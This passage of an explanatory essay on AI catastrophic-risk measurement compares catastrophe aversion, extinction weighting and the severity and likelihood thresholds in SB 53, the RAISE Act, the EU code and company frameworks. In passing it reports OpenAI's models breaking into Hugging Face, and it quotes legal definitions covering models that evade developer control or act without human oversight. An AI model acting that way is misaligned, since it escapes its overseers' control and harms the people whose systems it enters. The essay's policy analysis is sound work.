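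The regulator may even have to overrule everyone. Suppose engineers make C's disaster 1 per cent less likely, so that each person is slightly safer with C than with A. People who cared only about their own survival would all choose C, but the regulator would still choose A. Rheinberger and Treich point out that any rule that judges a risk by the pattern of its outcomes, rather than by each person's prospects, can conflict with unanimous preferences in this way. A defender of extra weight can reply that people also care about what would be left of their families and their society.

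### Harms that grow faster than the death toll

According to that reply, the harm of a disaster is more than the sum of its deaths. Rheinberger and Treich describe an example from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who imagines three environmental problems. One will certainly kill 200 people, another has a 50 per cent chance of killing 400, and the third has a 1 in a million chance of killing 200 million. All three have an expected death toll of 200. Sunstein would give the third priority, because he thinks that losing about two-thirds of the US population would be far more than a million times as bad for society as losing 200 people.

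There are good reasons to agree with him. After an ordinary accident, hospitals treat the injured, courts award compensation and unaffected regions send help. A large enough disaster would destroy these sources of help too. Rheinberger and Treich doubt, for example, that courts would still be working after a big asteroid impact. A disaster may also make recovery impossible, which *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty* calls "ruin", a term it borrows from insurance and probability theory. Ruin also rules out learning from the disaster, which operators can do after accidents like System A's.

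However, analysts can estimate the further damage directly instead of using an exponent, as Høj recommended for criterion lines. Suppose C's disaster had a 20 per cent chance of wrecking the world's food supply and killing another 2 billion people. Its average toll would then be 1.4 billion, and C would kill an average of 140 people a year instead of 100. This would make C worse than A even though every death counts equally. A critic can also dispute the 20 per cent estimate, whereas nobody can check an exponent of 1.2 in the same way.

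*Modeling the Societal Impact of Fatal Accidents* (Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1984) goes further and argues that no formula based only on the number of deaths can represent an accident's effect on society. One reason is that accidents are signals about the future. In AI, for example, the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models mattered mostly for what it suggested about later systems, which an exponent applied to its death toll would not measure.

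Some arguments for extra weight rest on when deaths occur rather than how many occur at once. *When Dread Risks Are More Dreadful than Continuous Risks* compares an event that kills 100 people at once with one that kills 10 people a year for 10 years, and looks at how much each reduces the population over time. If the 100 all die at the start of the decade, they lose 1,000 years of life within it, compared with 550 if ten people die at the start of each year. The difference arises because the 100 die sooner. System B's disaster is as likely to come late as early, so this difference gives no reason to think B worse than A.

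### Keeney's conflict between fairness and avoiding catastrophe

There is also an argument for giving large disasters *less* weight. Keeney (1980) proved in *Equity and Public Risk* that anyone who judges risks by the number of deaths and prefers to share risk equally must be catastrophe accepting.

For example, suppose one person has a 30 per cent chance of dying and another has a 10 per cent chance, and that their risks are independent. If a regulator instead gave each of them a 20 per cent chance, the expected number of deaths would still be 0.4.

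| | Risks of 30% and 10% | Risks of 20% each |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 63% | 64% |
| One person dies | 34% | 32% |
| Both die | 3% | 4% |

Equal shares make it more likely that both people die and more likely that neither does. A regulator who prefers equal shares trades two chances in 100 of a single death for one chance in 100 of no deaths and one chance in 100 of two deaths. That trade is an improvement only if two deaths together are less than twice as bad as one, which means an exponent below 1. Anyone who uses an exponent above 1 has to prefer the unequal split.

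The proof assumes that people's risks are independent, but in a catastrophe they aren't. Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2018), in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*, say that Keeney's result therefore has limited relevance to real disasters, and they extend the analysis to interdependent risks. For example, A, B and C each give everyone the same 1 in 80 million chance of death, so a regulator who wants equal risks has no reason to prefer one over another.

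Equality can also mean equality *afterwards*, which *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* includes separately in its model. If a coin toss decides which of two people dies, they are equal before the toss but not after it. If the toss decides whether both die or neither does, they are equal before and after. Equality afterwards therefore favours the largest catastrophes. By this standard, the fairest system would have a 1 in 80 million chance each year of killing everybody on Earth, which also kills 100 people a year on average. Few people would choose it over System A, so equality afterwards can't deserve much weight when achieving it means that everyone dies.

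### What surveys and experiments find

In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wrote that the public seemed to accept many small accidents more readily than rare severe ones that did less harm overall. Surveys have mostly found the opposite. Of the 19 results that Rheinberger and Treich list, 13 point to catastrophe acceptance, three point to catastrophe aversion, and three are mixed.

Slovic and his colleagues asked several hundred students whether they would rather reduce the frequency of accidents that kill one person or of accidents that kill 300. More than 70 per cent chose to reduce the accidents that kill one person. In a 1995 study of the London Underground, 20 per cent of 222 people thought 25 to 30 deaths in one accident were worse than the same number in separate accidents, while 67 per cent thought the separate accidents were worse. Rheinberger later estimated an exponent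 of 0.84 from people's choices about road accidents, and the top row of the earlier table uses that estimate. With that exponent, A is 13 times as bad as C.

Some of this acceptance may be a wish for fairness. In one experiment by Keller and Sarin, participants considered a case in which 100 islanders have been exposed to a fatal disease and there isn't enough serum to protect them all fully. Giving everyone the same dose leaves each islander with a 10 per cent chance of dying. Giving it all to the 50 northerners leaves them with a 5 per cent chance and the southerners with 15 per cent. Either way, ten people die on average. All but one of the 53 participants chose equal doses, which counts as catastrophe acceptance because the death toll then varies slightly more. But the variance is 9 instead of 8.75, and anyone is very unlikely to have chosen on the basis of such a small difference.

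People's choices also depend on how researchers describe the options. Tversky and Kahneman asked people to choose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600, one with a certain result and the other a gamble with the same expected number of deaths. The certain result was chosen by 72 per cent of people when the outcomes were described as lives saved, but by only 22 per cent when the same outcomes were described as deaths.

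The three results that showed aversion are hard to generalise from. In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* by Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), 100 of 118 people would rather let one unidentified person in 100 die for certain than give all 100 an independent 1 per cent risk. When Keller and Sarin repeated the question, 42 of 53 people preferred the independent risks. The second result came from 22 senior French officials responsible for public safety. The third came from a study in which the possible disaster was a nuclear accident, and people may simply dread nuclear accidents more than car crashes.

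People's fears can also differ from their considered choices. *The day after the disaster* (Liang, Rakow and colleagues, 2022) combined seven experiments in which 841 students played a computer game, choosing houses in different villages. In one village, a disaster struck about once in 100 rounds and hit 90 per cent of the houses. In another, it struck once in 10 rounds and hit 9 per cent, so any given house had the same risk in both. Players were more likely to move away after a large disaster than after a small one, but over the whole game they chose the two villages about equally often. However, the players were risking only points, not lives.

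Almost all of these studies involve small numbers of deaths, usually below 1,000. *The Risks We Dread* suggests that people are especially sensitive to risks that could kill about as many people as they know well. In one study, that number was between 20 and 100 for most of the Dutch participants. If that is right, people fear a risk of a billion deaths barely more than a risk of a million. A regulator who used opinions about train crashes to set the exponent for AI catastrophes would be extrapolating by a factor of a million or more, from answers that change with the wording of the question.

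### Extinction

The philosopher Derek Parfit asked people to compare peace, a war that kills 99 per cent of humanity and a war that kills everyone. He expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only extinction prevents all future generations from existing.

Let $N$ be the number of people alive and $F$ the number who would later be born if a war killed 99 per cent of them. Compared with peace, that war would mean the loss of $0.99N$ lives. A war that killed everyone would mean the loss of a further $0.01N + F$. The second loss is larger than the first if $F$ is more than $0.98N$, or about 7.8 billion people. Far more people than that were born in the past 2,000 years, so Parfit's conclusion doesn't depend on humanity settling space. It also assumes that the survivors would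 recover, that their descendants' lives would be worth living, and that it is a loss if people who could have existed never do.

Many philosophers reject the last of these, because somebody who is never born isn't there to be harmed. On their view $F$ counts for nothing, and the last 1 per cent adds only about a hundredth of the harm of the first 99. (They may still mourn the end of science, music and everything else that people hoped would outlast them.)

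Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, put a version of Parfit's question to the public, with 80 per cent of people dying instead of 99. Among British participants who ranked the three outcomes in the expected order, 23 per cent thought the step from 80 per cent dying to everyone dying was worse than the step from no one dying to 80 per cent. The share rose to 50 per cent when the researchers reminded participants that survivors could have a long future, and to 77 per cent when they described that future as a utopia. Most people therefore seem to overlook the future until someone mentions it, rather than reject Parfit's reasoning.

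But people can think extinction uniquely bad without making its prevention their top priority. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* by Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), the median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5 per cent, but said it would have to reach 30 per cent before preventing it should be society's highest priority. The median Chinese answers were 15 and 40 per cent. In a later experiment, the researchers first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. This lowered the chance of extinction they required from 20 to 9.5 per cent, but they ranked preventing extinction no higher against healthcare or education. Training people in expected value for 10 to 15 minutes didn't change their priorities either.

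Counting future people makes C's expected harm far larger. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives at least $10^{16}$ future lives as a conservative estimate, which is more than a million times the number of people alive now. Suppose that C's disaster has a 1 per cent chance of ending in extinction. The yearly chance of extinction is then 1 in a billion, and the expected loss is 10 million future lives a year, compared with 100 present ones. This result depends almost entirely on two guesses, the 1 per cent and the $10^{16}$.

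### When tiny probabilities decide everything

When the stakes are this large, almost any probability is enough to decide a comparison of expected values. Suppose a government can either save 1,000 people for certain or fund a project that might reduce the chance of extinction by 1 in a trillion. With $10^{16}$ future lives at stake, the project saves 10,000 lives on average, so expected value favors it. But nobody can tell a reduction of 1 in a trillion from no reduction at all, or from a slight increase. Weitzman's dismal theorem has a similar weakness, because its answer depends on the floor set on consumption. Philosophers have proposed several ways to avoid this problem, but each has drawbacks.

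One is to put an upper limit on how bad an outcome can be, which economists call *bounded utility*. For example, the loss of $x$ lives could count as

$$\frac{Kx}{K+x}$$

with $K$ equal to 10 billion. Small losses count almost in full, and no loss ever counts for more than 10 billion deaths. The project is now worth about a hundredth of a life, so the government saves the 1,000 people. But losses near the limit stop mattering. The difference between losing $10^{15}$ lives and losing $10^{16}$ counts for only 90,000 deaths, although it is a difference of 9 million billion lives. The formula also gives each death in a larger disaster less weight, which is the reverse of catastrophe aversion. And somebody has to choose $K$.

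Another approach is to treat very small probabilities as zero. In the eighteenth century the French naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything less likely than 1 in 10,000. This rule would exclude the project, and also System C if the probability is measured over a year. Over 10,000 years, C's probability is about 1 in 1,000, so the rule would no longer exclude it. System B's probability is exactly 1 in 10,000 over one year, below that over one day and well above it over ten years. As with the criterion lines, a company could get any danger ignored by dividing its activity into small enough pieces.

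*Risk-weighted* theories, such as the philosopher Lara Buchak's, keep every outcome but let its weight depend on how it ranks among the possible outcomes. A cautious version rates a risk by the average number of deaths in the worse of two random years. This gives A about 152 deaths and B and C about 200 each, so it justifies some extra concern for rare disasters without letting their size dominate the result. But it also doubles the weight of the 1 in a trillion chance. To solve that problem, the weights would have to shrink for rare outcomes. If a disaster counted in proportion to the square of its probability, the project would lose, but B would score only a hundredth of a death and C a hundred-thousandth. Critics also object that people who follow such theories may want to abandon a plan halfway through, even though everything has gone as they expected.

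None of these rules is appealing enough to base a safety standard on. It is more practical to do one calculation for people alive now and a separate one for everyone who might live later, with the assumptions stated. In many cases both calculations will support the same decision, but when only the second supports a policy, the public should know that.

### Critics of extinction in AI policy

Several writers in 2026 argued that talk of extinction has already distorted AI policy. Homeland Security Newswire's *In AI and Nuclear Alike, Extraordinary Claims Need Extraordinary Evidence* says that once extinction enters a calculation, almost any sacrifice to avoid it becomes tolerable. It argues for judging such claims by their probability instead, as physicists on the atomic bomb project did in 1942. They worried that an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, so they calculated whether the reaction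 could sustain itself and found that it couldn't.

The complaint is fair when the stakes are $10^{16}$ lives, but it fails if the calculation counts only people alive now. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert forecast is equivalent to a chance of about 0.07 per cent a year that AI kills a tenth of humanity. This implies an average of at least 570,000 deaths a year, without counting future people or giving large catastrophes extra weight. A safeguard that removed 1 per cent of the risk would save about 5,700 lives a year. At $8 million a life, it would be worth up to about $46 billion a year, which is a lot of money but not "almost any cost". If the forecast is 100 times too high, the limit drops to $460 million. The critics are right that the answer then depends on the probability, and no validated method produced this one. But the physicists of 1942 did their calculation before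 the test, using a theory of nuclear reactions that they had good reason to trust. If we follow their example, the people who want to go ahead bear as much of the burden of proof as the people who warn them.

Two writers in Breakthrough Journal object that extinction is too high a standard. They describe a 2025 RAND study of ways AI might cause extinction, which ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough usable warheads to kill everyone. By that standard, a war that killed hundreds of millions would not count. They want policy to concentrate on plausible catastrophes, especially those in which people misuse AI. This is a good argument against any measure that counts only extinction. Someone who cares mainly about future generations can accept much of it, since a war on that scale might make recovery less likely.

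Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, breaks risk down into the probability of a hazard, what is exposed to it and how vulnerable that is. He says warnings about extinction assume the largest possible exposure, every human life until the sun burns out, but are vague about the hazard. In the usual stories, an engineered virus or a nuclear weapon kills people, and AI only makes it cheaper or available sooner. He asks why the people who give these warnings aren't also calling for more spending on epidemics and disarmament.

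Making a biological weapon available sooner can matter a lot if vaccines and detection would otherwise have had time to improve. Still, Benthall is right that the best place to stop a disaster may be outside the AI system. Mandatory screening of synthetic DNA orders, one of the measures the Forecasting Research Institute's biology experts considered, would also stop people who had never used AI.

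## The measures that AI laws and company frameworks use

AI laws and company safety policies define catastrophic risk. Most specify how severe a harm must be, or what a dangerous model can do, and describe probability only with words such as "material". California and New York have gone furthest in quantifying severity.

### Fifty people or a billion dollars

California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. The law covers developers of models trained with more than $10^{26}$ calculations and places most of its duties on those with over $500 million in yearly revenue. It defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the law's text in the online AI legislation archive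 AGORA, limits these incidents to ones in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or commit what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.

The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has a nearly identical definition. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's article *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

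Each law therefore sets a minimum severity, as a failure threshold does, but no maximum probability, and it doesn't define "material". Systems A, B and C all exceed the minimum, because even A's accidents kill 100 people each. A's yearly accident is clearly a material risk. Lawyers could disagree about C, arguing either that a 1 in 10 million chance is too remote to be material or that almost any chance of a billion deaths is material.

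The floor also treats serious injuries like deaths, so an incident that seriously injures 51 people and kills nobody is above it, while one that kills 50 and does little other harm is below it. A floor this crude may be good enough for these laws, which mainly require companies to publish safety frameworks and report incidents. Neither law sets a level of risk at which a company must withhold a model.

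MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* reports that an earlier draft of SB 53 set the floor at more than 100 people and counted harm from a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". The final law halved the number and dropped "scheme, or course of conduct", and the second change mattered at least as much as the first. If an AI system stole $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, the earlier draft might have counted the $2 billion total as one course of conduct. Under the final wording, the thefts would probably be 200,000 separate incidents, each far below the floor. The final law, like an F-N curve, applies to single events rather than yearly totals.

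New York's bill originally set a floor of 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). It also had a stricter test of likelihood, requiring that harm be a "probable consequence" of what the developer did, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. If "probable" meant more likely than not, Systems B and C would have fallen outside the law. The governor then reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace it with California's text. California's wording replaced much of the bill in the compromise described in MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, so New York's final floor came from a political bargain.

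### Risk acceptance in the European code

European law sets no comparable threshold for deaths. The AI Act's definition of systemic risk, as quoted by the consultancy Emergo by UL, refers to a "significant impact" on the EU market and foreseeable harm to public health and safety, among other things. Koessler and colleagues note that the act also requires safety measures to take account of the severity and probability of the risks, so it includes both parts of a risk threshold but gives no numbers for them.

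Companies that sign the EU's code of practice commit to specifying "systemic risk acceptance criteria" and determining whether their model's risks are acceptable. They must use the answer to decide whether to go on developing, selling or using the model, according to the summary of Commitment 4 on artificialintelligenceact.eu. California requires less, because companies there have to review their risk assessments before release but no law specifies what they must conclude. The EU commitment sets no common limit, so one signatory could accept a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of a disaster and another only 1 in a million, and each could still apply its own criteria consistently.

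The code follows a promise that 16 companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul to set thresholds at which severe risks would be "intolerable" without adequate safeguards. Koessler and colleagues point out that the companies could define these thresholds by a model's capabilities, by estimates of risk or in other ways, but most chose capabilities. Anterola and colleagues cite a review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, that found capability thresholds in nine of 12 company policies.

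### What the companies measure

Companies set different kinds of thresholds for cyberattacks, and Google DeepMind's comes closest to a measure of expected harm. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), version 3.1, defines "critical capability levels" at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company adds safeguards. A model reaches the level for cyberattacks if it helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons uses the same phrase.

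The phrase has no number attached and could refer to either of two measures. If a model added System B's risk, a 1 in 10,000 chance a year of a biological attack that kills a million people, the additional expected harm would be 100 deaths a year. If "severe scale" describes the expected harm, Google DeepMind has to decide whether 100 deaths a year is severe. If it describes the attack, a million deaths is obviously severe, and Google DeepMind has to decide how much extra probability is too much.

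Version 3.1, published in April 2026, also added lower "tracked capability levels", including one for weapons that could do significant but not severe harm. It was still the newest version in late September, according to Rijo (2026) in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI*. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), from October, assesses the company's latest model against both kinds of level. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by frontierrisk, welcomes the new levels but objects that the framework still relies on the company's own judgement, with little outside accountability. The lack of numbers makes this problem worse, because outsiders can't check a judgement about "severe scale" without knowing what the company means by it.

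OpenAI's cyber thresholds describe what a model can do. In the April 2025 version that Anterola and colleagues quote, a model is "High" if it removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, for example by automating entire operations against reasonably well-defended targets. It is "Critical" if, among other things, it can find and exploit serious unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. Neither definition includes deaths, financial losses, probability or a baseline.

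Such a threshold can still change what a company does. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that its model Astra was the first to reach the Critical level. Rediff's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Launch Advanced AI; Astra Sparks Monitoring Concerns* (2026) reports that Astra had found two previously unknown software flaws in an internal test. OpenAI delayed parts of the release by several weeks to build stronger protections, and at first limited the most advanced cyber features to vetted users. It could take these steps without estimating the probability of a disaster. However, the public cannot tell from the Critical label how much risk is left after the protections.

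Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, from February 2026, has no cyber threshold. According to Anterola and colleagues, an earlier version named dangerous cyber abilities but said that the exact threshold was not yet clear, and version 3.0 dropped the category. Anthropic still tests for these abilities, but the policy does not commit it to applying safeguards if a test gives a particular result.

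| Rule | Severity | Likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion, in a single incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
| EU code, Commitment 4 | No number | No number; each company specifies its own criteria |
| Google DeepMind's cyber threshold | "Severe scale" | "Expected", without a number |
| OpenAI's cyber thresholds | Not stated | Not stated |
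| Anthropic's policy, version 3.0 | No cyber threshold | No cyber threshold |

The same model can meet OpenAI's High threshold but not Google DeepMind's. A model that could break into well-defended companies would still have High abilities if defenders had already used it to repair the flaws it exploits, but the added harm might be small. A less capable model could meet Google DeepMind's threshold but not OpenAI's if a very large number of criminals used it.

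Some thresholds measure a model's effect on AI development rather than harm. Google DeepMind has one for models that substantially speed up AI development and another for models that can fully automate the work of any team at Google that is improving AI. The worry is that much faster progress would make many other dangers worse. Those dangers would have to be estimated before such a threshold could be placed on an exceedance curve. Anterola and colleagues instead propose a common limit based on the rate of AI progress.

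### How a risk limit can set a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues argue that limits on risk are better in principle than limits on capability, because risk is what society cares about. A capability threshold is a proxy for risk, so it may require costly safeguards for a model that few attackers would use, or require none for a model that attackers use in an unexpected way. Companies that set thresholds separately for each danger may also accept a far greater risk from cyberattacks than from biological weapons without noticing. But testing what a model can do is much easier than estimating how many people it will kill. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk limits to choose their capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on those thresholds when deciding whether to release a model.

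Suppose a regulator decides that AI may add at most 1 in 10,000 a year to the frequency of biological attacks that kill at least 1,000 people. Analysts estimate that five groups a year attempt such an attack, and that each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The baseline frequency is then 5 in 100,000 a year, and the highest acceptable total is 15 in 100,000. If the number of groups stays at five, AI may raise each group's chance to at most 3 in 100,000. The analysts would look for a laboratory test that a model could pass only if it could triple an attacker's chance of success, and that test would become the capability threshold.

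If AI also encouraged five more groups to try, each of the ten could have at most a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of success. The threshold would have to move to a much easier test, even though the model had not changed. A company that sets its threshold without such a calculation still assumes some number of attackers, but nobody can see or correct that assumption.

A third kind of threshold is based on the computing power used in training. It is the easiest to measure and the least closely related to harm. Koessler and colleagues would use it only to pick out models that need a closer look. The EU does this at $10^{25}$ calculations, and California and New York do it at $10^{26}$.

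### Objections to risk limits

Koessler and colleagues consider the main objection to risk limits to be that risk estimates are unreliable, because there are few past incidents and no one has all the relevant information. Companies know what their models can do and how people use them, while governments have intelligence about who might attack and how well society could cope. In the example above, a company could measure how much its model helps in the laboratory but would have to guess the number of groups, which matters just as much.

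If a risk limit can stop a release, the company's analysts also have an incentive to estimate the risk as just below it. One proposed remedy is to have different experts estimate the probability of each stage of an attack, such as acquiring a pathogen and releasing it, so that no single person controls the result. This makes deliberate manipulation harder, but small biases compound when the estimates are multiplied. If five experts each give a probability that is a third too low, the product is about 13 per cent of the true figure. Koessler and colleagues also suggest that regulators check the estimates or make their own, which would require regulators to have considerable expertise.

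The law offers limited protection against poor estimates. California forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. An honest estimate that is a hundred times too low could therefore be legal. In New York, a large developer that breaks its own safety framework faces a penalty of up to $1 million, and up to $3 million for later violations. This gives companies a reason to keep their frameworks vague, because it is easier to prove in court that a company exceeded a numerical limit than that it misjudged "severe scale".

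Others object that AI has too many uses for a developer to foresee or be responsible for all the consequences, much as an electricity company isn't responsible for everything people do with electricity. Koessler and colleagues accept this as a reason to limit which harms count. They think the case for including a harm is strongest when a single event causes it on a large scale and no downstream company could be held accountable.

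They reply that a risk limit should, for now, inform decisions without determining them. If an estimate exceeded the limit, the company might have to notify its board or a regulator, or pay for more tests by outsiders. It could even keep a capability threshold that its own estimates suggest is too lenient, if the model's benefits are large or the estimates seem unreliable. A determined company could use that exception to ignore almost any limit. But a company that had to publish the limit, the estimate and its reasons for overriding them would reveal far more than one that announces only that a model is "High".

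### When every company measures against the others

A limit on marginal risk also needs a baseline, and Ziosi and colleagues found that developers choose different ones. Koessler and colleagues say that any limit should be on the absolute increase in risk, because a 5 per cent rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5 per cent rise in deaths from shark attacks. But an absolute limit doesn't stop risk from accumulating if the baseline moves.

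Suppose five companies each release two models a year and attackers always use the most capable one available. Every company promises that a new model will add no more than 1 in 10,000 a year to the frequency of attacks that kill a million people, compared with the best model already on the market, and every new model adds exactly that much.

| Models released so far | Frequency added by the newest model | Frequency added by AI altogether | Expected extra deaths a year |
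|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 5 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 | 500 |
| 10 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 | 2,000 |

After two years, the companies have together added 20 times the risk that any one of them considers acceptable, although each has kept its promise. If they had compared each model with a world without AI, only the first model would have passed.

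A moving baseline can also make it seem that no company is responsible for a large risk. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and either model alone would add 1 in 1,000 a year to the frequency of attacks. If the baseline for each model includes the other, neither adds any risk, because attackers could switch between them. Yet the added risk would remain in full unless both were withdrawn. The legal "but-for" test, which Koessler and colleagues suggest as a minimum condition for attributing harm to a model, has the same weakness, because each company can truthfully claim that the attack would have happened without its model.

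Companies have a reasonable argument for taking their competitors into account. A company that withholds a model while a rival sells an equally dangerous one gives up the benefits without making anyone safer. Anterola and colleagues report that OpenAI takes other developers' behaviour into account by considering marginal risk, that Anthropic calls safety "a collective action problem", and that Google DeepMind says its framework can protect society only if other developers take similar precautions. But this argument applies to one company deciding what to do while the others stay as they are. A regulator can restrict all of them at once, so it has no reason to treat the rivals' models as fixed.

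Current rules differ in whether their baselines move when a competitor releases a model. Google DeepMind's doesn't, because it is a world without generative AI. The California and New York laws come close to this for information. They exclude risks from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the general-purpose kind of AI that these laws cover. So a developer can't use this exclusion just because a rival's chatbot gives the same instructions for making a weapon. The exclusion doesn't apply to attacks that a model carries out by itself, and companies could still argue about how much their own model contributed to those.

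### Who could set a number

Somebody would have to choose the total risk that all developers may add and divide it among them. Koessler and colleagues, who would prefer regulators to do this, note that companies already make the decision implicitly whenever they release a model. Better estimates would help but couldn't settle what the limit should be. Suppose everyone agrees that a model would save 300 lives a year through better medicine but would also create System B's 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million people. On average, the model would prevent 200 more deaths a year than it caused. Someone who judges by the average would allow it, while someone who wants the chance of a million deaths kept below 1 in a million would ban it. The people who benefit from the medicine also may not be the ones who die in the attack.

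Other industries have had to make similar choices. Koessler and colleagues mention that US nuclear regulators consulted the public when they set their safety goals, and that American oil and gas facilities face stricter limits on risks to people in schools, hospitals and prisons. A legislature can decide that schoolchildren deserve more protection than office workers, and answer to voters for it, but nobody can derive that from a risk calculation. Deciding how cautious to be when the estimates are poor is the same kind of choice. A strict limit will sometimes block a safe and useful model, and a lenient one will sometimes let a dangerous model through.

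Neither state has assigned anyone to choose a probability. Every year from 2027, California's Department of Technology must review how SB 53 defines the models and developers it covers. The review doesn't include the definition of catastrophic risk, so adding a probability to that definition would probably take a new law. In New York, the office that will administer the RAISE Act can recommend changes to the act in its annual reports, which start in 2028.

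A state legislature would also be choosing for people it doesn't represent. American nuclear regulators consider the population within 50 miles of a plant when they set their limit on risk to society, but an AI service is available worldwide and may cause harm anywhere. About half a per cent of the world's people live in California, so nearly everyone System C could kill would have no vote on a limit set there.
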